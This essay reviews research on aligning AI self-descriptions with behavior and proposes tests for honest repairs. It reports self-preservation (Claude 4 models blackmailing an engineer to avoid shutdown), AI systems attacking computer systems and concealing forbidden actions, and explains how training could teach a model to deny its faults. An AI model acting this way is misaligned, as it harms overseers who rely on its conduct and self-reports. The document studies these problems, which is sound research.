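A developer who wants a model to behave as it describes itself may do better to teach it why that behavior is right than to reward each instance where its behavior matches the description. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, after finding that Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

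Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced misbehavior across three kinds of dilemma only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning openly about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it down to about 1%.

A much smaller set of conversations worked just as well, although they looked nothing like the test. In them, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the trained model still misbehaved 19% of the time. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated audit than the models trained on the temptations themselves, which suggests that it had learned more than how to pass the test.

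Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though few of the stories related to blackmail. In separate runs, the benefit of training on such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Those results support a broad effect on conduct, but the dilemmas are fictional, and the researchers say they cannot rule out harmful actions that their tests do not detect. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from the same company, was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He also mentions that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden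 actions.

Both accounts can be true, because advice about ethics can improve what a model does in a story about blackmail without improving what it does in every task that companies now give to agents. Kutasov and colleagues trace the original problem to a similar gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted mostly of conversations and included hardly any work with tools. A developer therefore has to test a claim such as "I act on my principles" in each kind of work where someone will rely on it.

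Lindsey also gives a reason to base those tests on models' behavior. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its chain of thought may show less of what drives its decisions.

A developer can train a model to follow whatever principles it is given, rather than build particular principles into its weights. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained five open models to draft a reply, criticize the draft against a list of principles in the prompt, and revise it if necessary. The researchers sampled a different list for each training example so that the models could not memorize one. In 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons on principles the models had not seen, an AI judge preferred their replies to those of models that had only received the principles as instructions. The trained models also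 beat models that were prompted to criticize and revise but not trained to do so.

This training might let a developer make a self-description true by putting it in the prompt and having the model check its work against it. Mahajan and colleagues found that models rarely decided more consistently when the prompt contained their own stated ranking of values, but none of those models had this training. A win rate also doesn't measure how often a model complies with its principles, because the better of two replies can still break one. Many of the principles concern qualities that a judge can see in one reply, such as friendliness, but one reply can't show whether a model would have given the opposite argument equal weight. The judge also didn't check whether the written criticism caused the revision.

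### Changing what a model says about itself

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, give developers a reason not to assume that changing only the description is safe. They trained ten open models on short first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each trained version learned reactions written from one of six beliefs about the self, such as "I am incapable" or "I am lovable". The reactions almost never named the belief.

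The models then answered a questionnaire about other matters, including how they would cope with a problem and how they would explain an event. Each question offered six replies, one for each belief. The share of replies that fit the trained belief rose by 14 to 24 percentage points, from one in six. Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not have this effect.

The researchers found that the training changed the models' behavior as well as their questionnaire answers. Models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable were about three to six times as likely as models trained on the opposite belief to answer "I don't know" to factual questions they could answer correctly.

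The result from Wu and colleagues makes it unsafe to assume that training a model to say different things won't change how it behaves. They did not train models on disclaimers, though, and a sentence such as "I may be biased" is much milder than pages of self-doubt. Still, a developer who trains a model to sound humble might find that it withholds correct answers, and its behavior would then match its words for a bad reason.

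### Tests of an honest repair

A repair is honest if it leaves people who rely on the new description better informed, or if it actually changes the behavior to match the old description. Five tests can distinguish such repairs from rewording that only sounds better.

A model's description of its reasoning has to rule out some behavior. A developer can check this before running any experiment by asking what the model could do that would prove the description false. "Be safe" and "I weigh considerations appropriately" fail this check. "I rarely change a verdict when the only new information is that the user disagrees" passes, because a high rate of such changes would refute it.

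The description also has to predict the model's behavior in cases that played no part in training or in writing the description. An observer should predict more accurately with it than with no description or with a generic sentence about AI assistants. The cases should come from a fixed set, because if an examiner writes them from the description, as Gemini did for the 92% result, a model can improve its score by describing itself less ambitiously. They should also include kinds of work that the training left out, since Kutasov and colleagues found that direct training on one type of dilemma brought little improvement elsewhere.

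Researchers should compare the description with behavior measured after the last round of training, and measure the behavior again after every later update to the model. Training on descriptions can change behavior, as it did for some of the models that Blandfort and Pawar trained on their own records. Descriptions can also improve faster than behavior, as they did when Vaugrante and colleagues retrained their smaller models.

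An honest description includes tendencies that make the model look bad. Models tend to predict less harm from themselves than from AI agents in general, so developers should look for errors in the model's favor. They can test whether a model reports a fault they already know it has. They should run the same test on a version without the fault, because a report is weak evidence if the model would give it either way, as Karvonen and colleagues' smaller model did after training.

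Finally, the improvement must not come from punishing admissions. Suppose that admitting a fault costs a model a penalty $c$ during training. Denying it costs $F$, but only if a check exposes the denial, which happens with probability $q$. Denial is the cheaper choice whenever

$$qF<c$$

With $q=0.3$, $F=1$ and $c=0.5$, the average penalty is 0.3 for a denial and 0.5 for an admission. Training would make denials more common, even though the developer penalizes an exposed denial twice as heavily as an admission. The fault would seem to disappear from the model's self-reports but continue in its behavior.

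A developer can avoid this by penalizing the fault only in runs where nobody asks about it, and by rewarding self-reports only for accuracy. The explanation training in *Self-CTRL* roughly follows this pattern, because an unwelcome rule that fits the behavior scores as well as a flattering one. Even so, the published examples contain no frank admissions. Llama would draft a policy that put an AI in charge of people's work, but it did not mention this when asked what it would write for such requests.

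### Three repairs

For the model that calls itself open-minded and is not, the easiest repair is a modest disclaimer, such as "I can be biased toward my first impression, so please check my reasoning." This fails most of the tests, even though it sounds candid. No behavior could prove it false, since "can be" covers both a model that never favors its first impression and one that always does. Reading it wouldn't help an observer predict the model's behavior. It would also be equally true before and after a real improvement, so it can't show whether the model has improved. It does no harm as a general warning on a product page, provided nobody treats it as evidence that the model can describe its own behavior accurately.

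An accurate but unflattering description is much better. Given its record in Suttle and Lillis's legal study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with longer thinking could say, "In legal cases, I reverse about half of my decisions when you argue back, and far fewer when I meet the same argument in a fresh prompt." New cases could prove this wrong, and a user who reads it can start a new conversation before asking for a ruling.

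The description needs to keep the words "in legal cases" because a model can behave quite differently elsewhere, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did. People who don't read the description are still exposed to the fault. A later round of training for a more appealing character could also remove the admission while leaving the habit.

A real change in how the model updates its beliefs is the most valuable repair, but also the easiest to fake. The Martingale Score is zero for an ideal reasoner, but it is also zero for a model that never changes its beliefs, because a change that is always zero cannot depend on the starting belief. A lower rate of giving way to users is just as ambiguous. Suppose a model changes its answer after 60% of strong objections and 50% of weak ones. Training that cut these rates to 15% and 10% would improve its sycophancy score, but the model would then disregard most good reasons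 to change its answer. Training that moved them to 70% and 15% would make it more open-minded, because the gap between the two rates would grow from 10 percentage points to 55.

To measure this, researchers need objections whose strength is beyond dispute. They could use two versions of one argument, one with a correct calculation and one with an error, and vary who makes it and how forcefully. If the model still changes its mind more often for the correct version on subjects outside the training, its old statement "I am open to changing my mind" has become roughly true without being edited. But the statement leaves out how often the model changes its mind and in which settings, so a better description would include the measured rates.

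### Ideals stated as aims

Developers have good reasons to let a model express an ideal that it does not yet meet. Users are entitled to know what standard to hold the model to, and a description of only its present habits would not show which of them are faults. Work by Kutasov and colleagues also suggests that describing a good character to a model helps produce one.

Some of their training documents described what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, and others described what Claude tends to be like in practice. If the training fails, the first kind is still true, but the second kind may teach the model something false about itself. Developers could do without the second kind if the first changes behavior equally well, but someone would have to test that.

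An aim needs different wording from a factual claim. "I weigh both sides" is a factual claim that evidence can contradict. Adding "I try to" is not enough, because most people hear it as a modest claim of success, yet no test result could contradict it. A clear statement of an aim names the standard and who set it, and keeps any claim about performance separate. For example, a model could say, "Anthropic wants me to judge an argument the same way whoever makes it. In tests of this version on legal cases, I changed my decision about five times as often when the argument came from the user." The model cannot remember those tests, so the developer would have to supply the result and update it for each new version. Without a result, the honest second sentence is "I don't know how well I do this."

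Models may already treat statements about an ideal differently from statements about themselves. Kutasov and colleagues found that a model trained on the constitution gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and that the gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. They see the gap as a sign that the model has not fully taken on Claude's character, and suggest eliminating it. But until the model's behavior matches the ideal, training it to give the ideal answer to both questions would train it to make false claims about itself.
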